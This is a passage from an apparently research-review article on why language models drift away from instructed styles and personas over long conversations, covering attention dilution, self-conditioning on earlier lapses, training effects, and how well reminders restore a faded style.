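Before post-training, the open model OLMo-2-7B had a ratio of 0.413 for informal English when tested in a chat format. After preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better, that ratio had dropped to 0.009, compared with 0.141 for formal English. Five commercial chatbots also hardly matched informal users, with ratios of at most 0.053. They matched British spelling somewhat more, at 0.089 to 0.207, and African American English almost never. Nigerian Pidgin was an exception, with ratios between 0.116 and 0.502.

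The models could write in these varieties to some extent when asked. Instructed to reply in the user's variety, OLMo-2-7B used features of African American English at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with about 1% without that instruction. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, using posts from Reddit and YouTube, that models adjusted only slightly to the styles of different social classes. They often produced a caricature, and were better at imitating the styles of higher classes.

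These results make it unlikely that a model told to write formally would slide into slang because its user does. It would more probably return to ordinary assistant prose, as fictional characters did during practical requests. A user who writes formally might slow the change a little, since models respond somewhat to formal requests. But Kou and colleagues tested single requests without a style instruction. Twenty messages full of slang might have more effect than one, particularly if the model's replies had already become less formal.

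### When two chatbots talk

Kandra and colleagues come closest to testing accommodation with instructed styles. They told copies of GPT-4o to speak in 17 different ways, such as "poetic and evocative" or "anxious and scattered", and paired each with every other to discuss what makes a good day. They took grammatical patterns from the second half of one speaker's lines and checked whether the partner had used them in the first half. For a pattern of average frequency, the odds that the partner had used it were about 22% higher than the odds for a speaker in an unrelated conversation. The same analysis of telephone calls between people gave about 26%.

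Reversion can't easily explain this result. If every copy had drifted towards GPT-4o's default voice, their grammar would also have become more like that of speakers in unrelated conversations. A second experiment is weaker evidence because reversion could explain its result. In 506 conversations between a "smooth and reassuring" speaker and an "analytical and precise" one, the speakers' grammar gradually became more similar, with the largest change near the beginning. This could also happen if both copies of the model were losing their instructed styles and returning to the same default. Neither experiment shows whether the poetic speaker still sounded poetic at the end.

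An earlier result, now mainly of historical interest, suggested that a chatbot can start following an instruction given only to its conversation partner. Li and colleagues asked LLaMA2-chat-70B the test question designed for its partner and scored the answer against the partner's instruction. For example, if the partner had been told to be very happy, they asked the model to describe its most disappointing experience and measured how positive the answer was. The model's score gradually rose over eight rounds.

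A model's happiness score can also rise without imitation. A model that stopped playing a gloomy character would sound happier as it returned to a cheerful default. To tell these apart, researchers would need to take the same measurement after conversations with a partner that wasn't told to be happy.

More recent models still take on a partner's role. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate as customers and sellers over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, and added medical consultations as a comparison. In one conversation, an agent meant to book a room began to talk like the hotel's staff. Across more than 2,500 conversations, agents took on their partner's role at rates from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. The switch typically began after an agent had taken seven or more turns. GPT-5 had the lowest average rate. Models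 that reason before answering did only slightly better than those that don't, with average rates of 32.8% and 37.7%. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a deal, so a developer who checked only for completed deals would have missed the problem.

Some of these failures may be reversion rather than accommodation. If the agents had only been imitating each other, sellers should have slipped into the customer's role about as often as customers slipped into the seller's, but the customers slipped more often. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may contain more examples of speaking for a business. A helpful hotel clerk is also much closer to the usual assistant than a guest haggling over the price.

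The way each agent's conversation history is built can also matter. In *SPASM* (2026), echoing was common when the program joined the messages together, but it disappeared in every combination of models tested when the program built the history differently. Some agents may therefore have failed to distinguish their own messages from the other speaker's, rather than gradually adopting the other speaker's style. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that poor experimental design can't fully explain their results. Explicit instructions to stay in the customer's role reduced the failures in their experiments but didn't eliminate them.

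Results from pairs of chatbots are a poor guide to how a model behaves with a person. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that a person would usually correct a model that began to speak for the wrong side. In their hotel example, the other agent continued without correcting the mistake. Two chatbots can also amplify each other's changes, because any shift in one becomes part of what the other responds to. People probably adapt less, since ChatGPT converged on its users' words much more strongly than they converged on its words.

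### Are models seeking approval?

Researchers can measure convergence in a transcript, but not a motive for it. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth think the cause is the first stage of training, in which models learn to continue documents that often have one author and a consistent style. On this view, a model matches the user for the same reason it would continue a novel in the novelist's style. Kandra and colleagues likewise think the way GPT-4o builds on earlier text resembles priming. Priming in people is usually thought to be short-lived, whereas a model has the exact words of the whole conversation available for as long as they fit in its context window.

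Convergence does not seem to come mainly from later training, even though that training rewards answers that people like and so might give models something closer to a wish for approval. If it did, later training should make models match their users more. In the experiment with human-written dialogues, models that had gone through later training generally matched the other speaker less than their base versions did, although they repeated more names. Kou and colleagues found that preference tuning reduced matching of informal users in all ten families of models they followed, and matching of British spelling in nine.

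Training can also increase matching if developers reward it. Kou and colleagues trained a small model on preference data in which a third of the pairs rewarded it for using the user's dialect to the right degree. Its convergence ratio on dialect features it hadn't been trained on rose by 0.173 compared with a control. The same method raised the ratio of a larger model, Qwen3-8B, by only 0.017. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), models fine-tuned on conversations with varied personal styles followed users' formality and emoji far more closely than a standard Llama model did. Training to please users can make a model match them more or less, depending on which answers are rewarded, so it isn't good evidence that models seek approval.

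OLMo-2-7B already preferred British spelling over stigmatised dialects before post-training, when nobody had yet rewarded it for pleasing users. The preference looks like a social motive because people also tend to converge towards prestigious speech, but British spellings may simply be more common in the text the model learned from.

Developers can also instruct a chatbot to match its users' style, but this can make its own style less consistent. *Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) used 162 real conversations to simulate a program that updates the style instruction after every user message. With unrestricted copying, the similarity between the chatbot's successive replies was 0.542 on a scale where 1 means identical style. Smoothing and capping the changes raised the similarity to 0.878 but reduced the match with the user by 17%. This differs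 from accommodation because the chatbot is following an instruction to copy the user.

Researchers could use a comparison like Bell's study of newscasters to test whether a model adapts to its audience or only copies the text in front of it. They could keep every user message the same and change only whether the system prompt describes the reader as, say, a judge or a teenager. If the replies differed in formality, copying the user's words couldn't explain the difference. That result still wouldn't be evidence of approval-seeking, because the model might only be using what it has learned about how people write to judges and teenagers.

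## Why does the instruction lose its hold if the model can still repeat it?

Models that have stopped following a style instruction can usually still repeat it, so simple forgetting is rarely the cause. This fits the fourth prediction drawn from human speakers, that they still know a style after they stop using it. Three other explanations are that the instruction gets a shrinking share of the model's attention weights, that the model copies its own lapses, and that its training favours the default voice. Researchers have tested the first two by direct manipulation, but mostly in tasks that have little to do with style.

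### Models that know the rule and break it

Before each reply after the first, Lin and colleagues asked speech models which style the user had requested. They used GPT-5 mini to judge whether the answers were correct. The table compares these recall rates with the compliance rates from the main experiment, both as percentages at the fourth reply.

| Model and style | States the instruction | Follows it |
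|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, sad | 100 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, Indian accent | 94 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, sad | 100 | 45 |
| Gemini Live, sad | 97 | 51 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, slow | 66 | 42 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, sad | 55 | 1 |

The two columns come from different conversations because the recall question helped some models keep to the style. But the gap also appears in conversations that included the question. GPT-4o mini named the sad style correctly every time, but its compliance still fell by an average of 30 points after the first reply.

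Step-Audio 2 mini is an exception. Its recall of the sad style fell from 85% at the second reply to 55% at the fourth. It sometimes named the wrong style or gave an answer unrelated to the question. Its speaking style may therefore decay partly because it fails to retrieve the instruction.

Text models also break rules they can still restate. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one standing rule per conversation and tested whether they still followed it after 3 to 12 turns. Whenever a reply failed, they copied the conversation up to that point and asked the model to restate the rule in the copy, so the question could not affect the reply being scored. The models failed 79 of 875 tests and correctly restated the rule after 70 of those failures (88.6%). Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other models still restated the rule correctly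 after 27 of their 32 (84.4%).

These figures are better evidence of a gap between recall and compliance than of decay, because the average pass rate fell only from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. They may also overstate the gap. A reply failed if it broke the rule or if it did the user's task badly, so some of the 70 replies may have kept the rule. The paper's tables also give different pass rates for GPT-5.4 mini, 98.4% in one and about 89% in another. A model can also break a rule because it is bad at carrying it out. In a follow-up with conversations of up to 50 turns, every late failure on a numerical rule came from miscounting within the reply.

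In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs, each with limits that the proposal had to respect. Over six turns, the user made requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component." After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to restate the brief. The final restatements were 97.3% accurate on average.

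With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, between 7.9% (GPT-5.4) and 93.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) of a model's final proposals departed from a limit it had just restated. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Claude scored 91% of these departures as stretching a limit without breaking it. Human raters found a violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure and in 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

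Compared with a control condition of the same length, in which the user just wrote "Continue," the pressure lowered the average compliance score by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. That supports the prediction that competing demands matter more than elapsed time. But a request for one more component conflicts directly with a limit on the size of a project, unlike the sums that the London students did while reading the news, which didn't conflict with a newsreader's accent.

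A model can also keep describing its character the same way while showing less of that character in conversation. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had seven models play people with different levels of ADHD in conversations of 18 turns. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the models rated their own symptoms in a questionnaire, and three judge models rated the symptoms that showed in the conversation, both on a scale from 0 to 36. For characters with strong ADHD, the self-reported score rose by 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18, while the observed score fell by 3.5. For moderate ADHD, the self-reported score did not change and the observed score fell by 2.4. The judges rated the whole conversation so far, so the latest replies may have changed more than these averages show.

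A follow-up, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), found the same decline in unscripted conversations but no detectable decline in scripted ones. The self-reports stayed level or rose slightly in both. The number of turns alone therefore doesn't make a character's manner fade.

### What a recall question tests

Repeating an instruction correctly is weaker evidence of memory in a model than in a person. The student called Fiona relied on memory when she described the newsreader style she had slipped out of. A model usually still has the instruction in its context window, so it only has to find the words and copy them. As Kruthof points out, asking a model to repeat its instruction tests whether the instruction is still readable, not whether the model remembers it.

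A question about the instruction also directs the model to it. The model can't answer "Which style did I ask for?" without using the instruction, but it can answer "How can I fight off sleepiness?" in any voice. The recall-compliance gap may therefore only mean that the instruction has a strong influence when the latest message is about it and a weak one when the message is about something else. The gap doesn't require a hidden conflict between what a model knows and what it does. It remains unclear why the weak influence was enough at the start of the conversation but not later.

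### How attention weights work

A transformer has a stack of layers, and each layer has several attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. To do this, each head goes through four steps:

1. It computes a list of numbers for the current token, called a query, and two lists for every token so far, called a key and a value.
2. It compares the query with each key to get a score. With d numbers in each list, the score for token j is s_j = (q · k_j) / √d.
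3. It turns the scores into weights with a formula called softmax.
4. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the result on.

For a text of n tokens, the softmax formula is

a_j = e^{s_j} / (e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + … + e^{s_n})

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. A token with a higher score gets a larger weight, but each new token adds a term to the denominator, which reduces the weights of all the others unless their scores rise.

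If all the scores are equal, each of the n tokens gets a weight of 1/n. An instruction of 50 tokens then receives 10% of the weight when the text is 500 tokens long and 1% when it is 5,000 tokens long. This loss of share is called dilution. A head can offset it by scoring the instruction higher than the rest of the text. To keep the instruction at 10% in a text of 5,000 tokens, the head must give each instruction token 11 times the weight of any other token, because 550 / (550 + 4,950) = 0.1. In a text of 50,000 tokens, the ratio must be 111.

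### A shared name

Attention weights, like the attention people pay to their speech, are limited, so more for one thing means less for another. But a person doing sums has less attention for pronunciation because the sums are hard, whereas in a model the amount of text dilutes the weight on the instruction. A long, easy message therefore takes more weight from the instruction than a short, difficult one.

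People and models also differ in how they recover. Fareed Zakaria's American pronunciation came back within seconds, once he had found his argument. Under simple dilution, switching to easier questions would not bring a model's style back, because the text that dilutes the instruction stays in the context window. People can also deliberately concentrate harder as distractions increase. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites an argument that transformers lack this kind of executive control. If dilution causes decay in models, models and people lose their styles for different reasons, even if the results look alike.

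### Does the instruction's share really shrink?

Li and colleagues measured the share of attention that one attention head in LLaMA2-7B placed on the system prompt over 12 conversations between two chatbots. The share stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If all tokens had equal weight, the share would have fallen smoothly with each new token, whichever chatbot wrote it.

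Li and colleagues explain this pattern with a simplified mathematical model. In this model, the tokens that a language model writes itself stay within a narrow region of its internal space, but the other speaker's tokens can widen that region and weaken the prompt's influence. The effect therefore depends on who wrote the text as well as how long it is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they found only that the falling share of attention and the decay occur together, so their measurements can't show that one causes the other. They also measured attention in a 7-billion-parameter model and decay in a 70-billion-parameter one.

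Lin and colleagues measured the average weight on the style instruction in Step-Audio 2 mini, the only model for which they report such figures. When the user had asked for slow speech, the instruction received 8.55% of the weight during the first reply, then 1.70%, 0.90% and 0.59% during the next three. For fast speech, the figures were 8.30%, 1.51%, 0.85% and 0.56%.

Unlike the single head in LLaMA2-7B, these averages look much like simple dilution. If every token received equal attention, 1 divided by the instruction's share would grow in proportion to the length of the text. For slow speech, the measured value rises from about 12 to 59, 111 and 169, an increase of roughly 50 with each reply. Equal attention would produce nearly the same figures if the conversation grew by a similar number of tokens each round. The paper gives no token counts to check this against, and an average over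 a whole reply would hide any plateau within it.

The attention weights on both instructions fell in almost the same way, but compliance fell differently. Compliance with the instruction to speak fast dropped mostly at the second reply, while compliance with the instruction to speak slowly kept declining. The instruction's share of attention therefore can't be the only thing that determines when the style fails.

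### A theorem about fading prompts

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) uses mathematics to study how much of a prompt remains in a model's internal activations as the text after it gets longer. The title refers to a result in physics that a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it.

To measure this, Xiang gives a model two different prompts, follows both with exactly the same text, and compares the activations t tokens later. Because the later text is identical, any remaining difference must come from the prompts. The theorem states that this difference, δ, can be no larger than

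δ(t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^{L−1} / t

where P is the length of the longer prompt, L is the number of layers, and C is a constant that depends on the model. A prompt can affect a late token by two routes. The late token can draw on the prompt directly, and that influence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t. It can also draw on tokens in between that have already absorbed something from the prompt. This second route, which Xiang calls relay, slows the loss and produces the logarithm in the formula. But t grows faster than any power of its logarithm, so the bound eventually approaches zero.

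The proof holds only if the model uses softmax attention over all the earlier text and its attention scores stay within fixed limits. The model must also rescale its activations before each layer's calculations, as most current designs do, and those activations must not be too close to zero before rescaling. Xiang checked this last condition on particular texts but did not prove it for all texts. The theorem doesn't cover models that attend only to a window of recent tokens, or models that increase their attention scores as the text gets longer.

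The word "conditional" in the title matters even more for style, because the theorem compares two prompts followed by the same text, while in a real conversation the prompt also changes what the model writes. A model told to write in French fills its context with French, and that text can keep it writing in French after the prompt's direct influence has faded. In a small test, Xiang let two models write freely and trained a simple classifier to identify which of two prompts had produced a short passage from late in the text. After 512 tokens, the classifier could still distinguish prompts in different languages 81% to 84% of the time, where chance is 50%. It could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in details, wording or genre.

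The theorem's bound is also too loose to be useful at the length of a normal conversation. In parts of Pythia-160m, a small research model, it becomes informative only when the text is more than ten million times as long as the prompt. For a 50-token prompt, that is over 500 million tokens.

In the deeper layers of trained models, the measured difference between prompts shrank roughly in proportion to 1/t^α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, making the text ten times as long leaves between 20% and 28% of the difference. In untrained networks with random weights, α was only about 0.2 to 0.5, so training made the prompt's influence fade faster. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives a trained model more relevant recent material to draw on, which displaces the prompt, but has not tested this.

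### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang also reduced dilution directly by raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens, with larger increases for longer texts. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25, so the prompt's influence lasted much longer. An equally strong boost to ordinary text just after the prompt lowered α only to 0.53. Dilution was therefore one cause of the prompt's fading in this model.

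The result is harder to apply to an assistant that drops an instructed style, such as talking like a sea captain. The experiment used Pythia-160m, a tiny model with no chat training, followed the prompts with text from Wikipedia, and measured a difference in activations. The boost also made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Xiang found that extra attention to a system prompt helped two small chat models keep answering in French, but the improvement in conversations with several turns was too small to be statistically reliable.

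Xiang's results also cast doubt on attention percentages as a measure of influence. In Pythia-160m, the attention weight on the prompt predicted how fast the prompt's influence faded, but only during a short stage of training. After that, tokens known as attention sinks, such as the first one in the text, attracted a lot of weight without carrying anything specific to the prompt. An instruction that receives 0.59% of the weight may therefore have more or less than 0.59% of the influence.

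Instructions can also keep their influence when they shouldn't. Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, gave models several requirements for a piece of code, withdrew one, and then asked for the code. The small model Qwen3-8B still carried out the withdrawn requirement in 1.1% of cases when there were two requirements and in 40.3% when there were eight. Stronger models did not make this mistake. Distance in the text alone doesn't explain it, because the withdrawal always came after the requirement and was therefore closer to the request for code. The number of turns since the withdrawal also made no detectable difference. At least for this kind of instruction, a model's difficulty in working out which rules still apply matters more than how far back they are.

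Some of the evidence on style is also hard to explain by dilution alone. The fictional characters faded faster during practical requests than during interviews, even after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed almost as sarcastic over 100 turns as at the start. Dilution probably weakens an instruction in most transformers, but other factors must determine whether the remaining influence is enough to maintain the style.

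### Does one lapse lead to another?

A model's earlier replies are part of the text it continues, so they can act as examples. If a model gives three replies in a captain's voice and then one in plain assistant prose, it has three examples of keeping the voice and one of dropping it. If the model follows the examples, one lapse makes the next more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

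To test this, the experimenters gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They marked a step correct if the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make the later steps wrong.

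To separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of length, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose. Smaller models also got worse when the history was entirely correct, so length had an effect of its own. The largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but still got worse with more errors.

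This is strong evidence that a model's own mistakes can cause further mistakes, because the experimenters changed only the history. It is weaker evidence about style, since a wrong total is a different kind of failure from a reply that has stopped sounding sad. Even small changes to the task can affect the result. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models only had to add 1 to a written counter at each step, and their count stayed accurate where the running totals had failed.

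The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models used their thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whatever the error rate in their history. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The reinforcement learning used to train these models rewards getting the task right, which may make them less likely to continue patterns in their context. The models' input also leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may approach each step more independently.

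Many recent chatbots reason before they answer, so self-conditioning may matter less for them than for the models in these tests. But reasoning protects some behaviours less than others. In the hotel and car negotiations between AI agents, reasoning models took on their partner's role only slightly less often than other models.

### What a few lapses could do to an average

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how self-conditioning could produce decay. Suppose that after a reply in the right style, a model lapses 5% of the time. If lapses had no effect on later replies, the share of replies in style would stay at 95% from the second turn on.

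Now suppose that a lapse is followed by another lapse 95% of the time. If p_j is the chance that reply j is in style, then

p_{j+1} = 0.95 p_j + 0.05 (1 − p_j)

Starting from p₁ = 1, the compliance rate falls to 69% at the tenth reply and 57% at the twentieth, then levels off at 50%. The average declines slowly even though each conversation switches abruptly between the two voices. This can happen without the instruction getting weaker. Zakaria showed no such decline because he recovered from each slip quickly.

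Self-conditioning can't explain the first lapse, though, and in some models the first lapse accounts for most of the loss. GPT-4o mini sounded sad in 85% of its first replies and 32% of its second, so at least 53% of conversations began in the right style and lost it by the next reply. The only earlier reply in those conversations was sad, so if the model had simply been copying itself, it would have stayed sad.

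The fictional characters raise the same problem, because they faded even after dozens of replies in the right voice. No published experiment appears to have tested self-conditioning on an instructed style.

### What training might contribute

The third explanation is how models are trained. Developers may train them mostly on short conversations, which give them little practice at following an instruction from 30 turns earlier. The rewards used in later training may also favour the voice of a friendly, helpful assistant, so a model uses that voice unless something strongly steers it towards another.

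Direct evidence on the length of training conversations is scarce. Lin and colleagues could not study the effect of training data because most developers of speech models don't disclose what it contains. Gemini Live kept an Indian accent that GPT-4o mini soon lost, which may reflect their training, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

There is slightly more evidence about rewards. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* brings together research suggesting that models learn to give agreeable, socially expected answers, which could draw them away from characters who don't speak that way. This fits the loss of sad and sarcastic voices better than the loss of an Indian accent, which isn't disagreeable. In Kou and colleagues' comparison of language varieties, preference tuning almost eliminated one model's tendency to match informal users, which shows that such tuning can change a model's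 manner.

A preference for the default voice would not cause decay by itself. If training only made a model reluctant to sound sad, the model should be about as reluctant in its first reply as in its fourth, so something else has to change during the conversation. Dilution could gradually weaken the instruction until the preference outweighs it. Together, the two would explain why the style fades and why the replies then sound like an assistant.

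*Prompting Against Persona Drift* describes work by Abdulhai and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reward models for staying in character and reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. This shows that training can help, but a lack of such training may not be the cause of the problem, because training could also make up for a weakness that has another cause, such as dilution.

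Some of the fading begins before chat training. Xiang followed Pythia-160m from random weights to the end of its training on ordinary text and found that the prompt's influence began to fade faster within roughly the first billion tokens. The short conversations used in later training can't have caused that change, though they might still lessen or worsen the fading. Xiang leaves open whether models trained on dialogue lose their prompts at a different rate.

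To test properly whether the length of training conversations contributes to decay, researchers could train two versions of one base model on the same replies. They would train one version on the replies in conversations of two or three turns, and the other on the replies joined into conversations of 50 turns. If the second version kept an instructed style for much longer, the length of training conversations would be a cause of decay. No such comparison appears to have been published.

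### Telling the explanations apart

Experimenters have manipulated dilution in a small text model, errors in an addition task, and training in models playing characters. But most of the evidence on instructed styles in long conversations still comes from observing several factors change together. As a conversation gets longer, the instruction's share of attention falls, lapses accumulate, and the number of turns gets further from what the model may have seen in training.

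Making three changes to the same conversation would help to distinguish between the explanations. The table shows what the simplest form of each explanation predicts for the style of the next reply.

| Change to the conversation | Dilution | Copying earlier lapses | Training on short conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral text without adding turns | Weaker style | No change | No change |
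| Rewrite earlier replies in the default voice, at the same length | No change | Weaker style | No change |
| Divide the same text into more turns | No change | No change | Weaker style |

Existing studies offer only hints about how these tests would turn out. In the long working sessions that Ding and colleagues copied, meaningless filler changed many models' manner less than real work of the same length did, so length alone did not account for the full change. But those models had not been instructed to use a particular style. Li and colleagues found that attention dropped sharply between replies, which suggests that turns themselves may matter, but each new turn in their conversations also added text from the other speaker. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping every word and speaker the same and changing only the markers that show where turns begin and end.

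## What brings a faded style back?

Reminders slow the loss of an instructed style more reliably than they reverse it. The fifth prediction, based on human speakers, was that a reminder restores the style. But most experiments start reminding the model before it has lost much of the style, so they provide more evidence about preventing decay than about reversing it. Their results also give some clues about why styles fade, although a remedy can work without removing the original cause.

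### Asking the model to restate its style

Lin and colleagues used their recall question as a remedy as well as a test. Before every user message except the first, the speech model had to say which style the user had requested. The table shows the degradation rate D, in percentage points, with and without this step.

| Model and style | Without restating | With restating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, sad | 65.3 | 30.3 |
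| GPT-4o mini, Indian accent | 49.7 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, slow | 20.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, sad | 26.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemini Live, sad | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, slow | 27.0 | 24.7 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini, fast | 27.0 | 29.0 |

Restating the style helped GPT-4o mini most. It did little for Step-Audio 2 mini, probably because that model often couldn't name the style correctly. Correct recall isn't enough, though, since Gemini Live almost always named the sad style but gained only 4 points.

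The recall question made the model retrieve the instruction and also put the name of the style close to the next reply. If the user had repeated the instruction instead, the name would have been just as close without any retrieval. An unrelated question in the same place would have shown whether any interruption helps. Without those two comparisons, it is hard to say which part of the exchange kept GPT-4o mini sounding sad.

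### Reminding simulated students of their role

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* contains the largest comparison of reminders, covering 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with strong or moderate ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, all four models rated 18 symptoms in the latest stretch of dialogue, giving a total from 0 to 54.

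The experimenters compared three kinds of message. A short reminder was two sentences telling the model to remember the persona in its system prompt. A full reminder repeated the whole persona. For a targeted correction, a separate model compared the latest symptom ratings with the first ones and wrote two to four sentences about the behaviour that had become too weak or too strong.

The short and full reminders came either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the total had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The targeted correction came only after a change of that size. The last column of the table shows how much each method slowed the decline from the second rating on, when the messages could first have an effect.

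| Message | First score | Last score | Slower decline by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All five methods slowed the decline, and none stopped it. The short reminders had no statistically significant effect on the students with moderate ADHD.

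The targeted correction was less complete than the 87% figure suggests. The score still fell by 7.7 points, 61% less than the 19.9 points lost without any message. At the later rate of 0.32 points per rating, only about 1.6 of those points were lost after the corrections began. The rest had been lost earlier, and on average the corrections didn't recover them, although they targeted the level of the first rating. This counts against at least the strong form of the prediction that a reminder restores a style.

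The same 18 symptoms guided the correction and measured its success, so the model may have learned to display those symptoms without becoming a more convincing student. The experimenters describe the result as exploratory. They didn't test targeted corrections on a fixed schedule, and the method combined several things that could each have helped, including a second model that read the recent dialogue.

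Reminding the model only when a monitor detected drift worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule. Such a monitor can react only after the model has slipped out of character. It also used more reminders, with the typical conversation triggering four full reminders or five short ones, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

Each reminder helped only briefly. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points over stretches with a full reminder and fell by 5.19 over stretches without one. With short reminders, it fell by 0.55 over stretches with a reminder and by 4.77 over stretches without one. These averages somewhat overstate the difference, because the stretches without a reminder include the steep drop at the start.

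### What the reminders suggest about the cause

If all tokens received equal attention, repeating an instruction once would barely offset its dilution. In a 5,000-token conversation, repeating a 50-token instruction would raise its share of attention from 1% to about 2%. If one repetition restores much of a style, the position of the repeated text, or the fact that the latest message is about the style, probably matters more than the number of tokens.

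The short reminder to the simulated students didn't describe the character, so it could work only by getting the model to make more use of the description in the system prompt. This fits the recall-compliance gap.

The success of the targeted correction suggests that a model may also have the description "easily distracted" available but fail to turn it into something the student would say about group work. The correction did this for the model. The experimenters treat this explanation as a hypothesis because their design can't separate the effect of the specific wording from that of the method's other advantages.

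The reminders are weaker evidence about copying. The experimenters deleted each reminder after one reply but left the reply in the conversation as a recent example of the character. One such example wasn't enough to keep the model in character. A model that only copied its latest replies should have stayed in character better, though the conversation also contained older replies in which the character had faded.

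The character did not return by itself either. The friend asked only sympathetic follow-up questions, which demand little, yet without reminders the symptoms kept fading until the end. Zakaria's American pronunciation did come back without a reminder.

### A demonstration and its placebos

Ding and colleagues tried to bring back the ordinary assistant manner after long working sessions by inserting four short messages, totaling about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. In the first, the user tells the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. A scripted reply acknowledges this. The user then asks for a one-line computer command with no introduction, and a second scripted reply gives one.

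After this exchange, nearly all of the 23 models scored close to 3, the most assistant-like rating. To find out why, the experimenters tried several other insertions with Claude Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

| Inserted text | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo about headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo about numbered lists | 2.16 |
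| Anchor | 2.91 |
| Anchor's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The placebos had the same four-message structure as the anchor but didn't mention the model's identity or preferences. They still produced between a quarter and nearly half of the anchor's improvement, so part of the effect is a reset that other short, disciplined exchanges can cause, and the rest depended on the anchor's content. The demonstration wasn't necessary for these questions, because giving the instructions once before the session and again just before the question worked slightly better.

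The anchor made Claude Opus 4.1 more guarded than it had been without a real session, so "restoring" isn't quite the right word for its effect. The model scored 2.77 after a real session followed by the anchor, but only 0.88 after meaningless filler. The anchor also came close to supplying the answers, since models read that they had no preferences before the experimenters asked for their favourite programming language.

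The two halves of the anchor had different effects. With the identity reminder alone, models gave guarded answers to personal questions, but when separately asked for a computer command, they used the required format only about 30% of the time. With the command example alone, they used it about 95% of the time, but their answers to personal questions didn't improve. A reminder may therefore bring back only the part of a style that it describes or shows. For instance, reminding a model to say "aye" might not bring back the rest of a sea captain's way of speaking.

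The anchor's wording made almost no difference to compliance with format rules that the anchor never mentioned. Claude Sonnet 5 followed four such rules in 82.1% of cases without an insertion, 90.2% with the anchor and 89.4% with the placebo about unit conversions.

### Keeping standing instructions separate

Another approach is to rebuild the model's input at every turn. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, use a small classifier to find messages that set a rule for the rest of the conversation, such as a limit on the length of every answer. Their system puts these rules at the front of each new input. It then adds the earlier exchanges most relevant to the latest message, in full or compressed, and leaves out the rest.

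With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the score for following standing instructions rose from 5.76 to 8.18. When the system selected earlier exchanges by topic but didn't protect the instructions, the score fell to 1.95. A rule to begin every reply with the letter "o" has little in common with a question about sport, so a search by topic will probably leave it out. The model then fails because the instruction is missing from its input, not because the instruction's effect has decayed.

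The score was 6.63 when the system kept all of the model's earlier replies and 7.89 when it discarded them all. Old lapses may have encouraged new ones, which would explain the difference, but discarding replies also shortens the text and so reduces dilution. The experimenters could have separated these explanations by replacing the old replies with neutral text of the same length.

The method depends on a classifier to recognise the instruction, and the classifier found 89% of the standing instructions in a test set. When Hong and colleagues removed all such instructions from the protected text, the score dropped to about 2.0, but adding one ordinary message to the text left the score at about 7.7. Protecting too much text is therefore safer than protecting too little.

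### Increasing attention to the instruction

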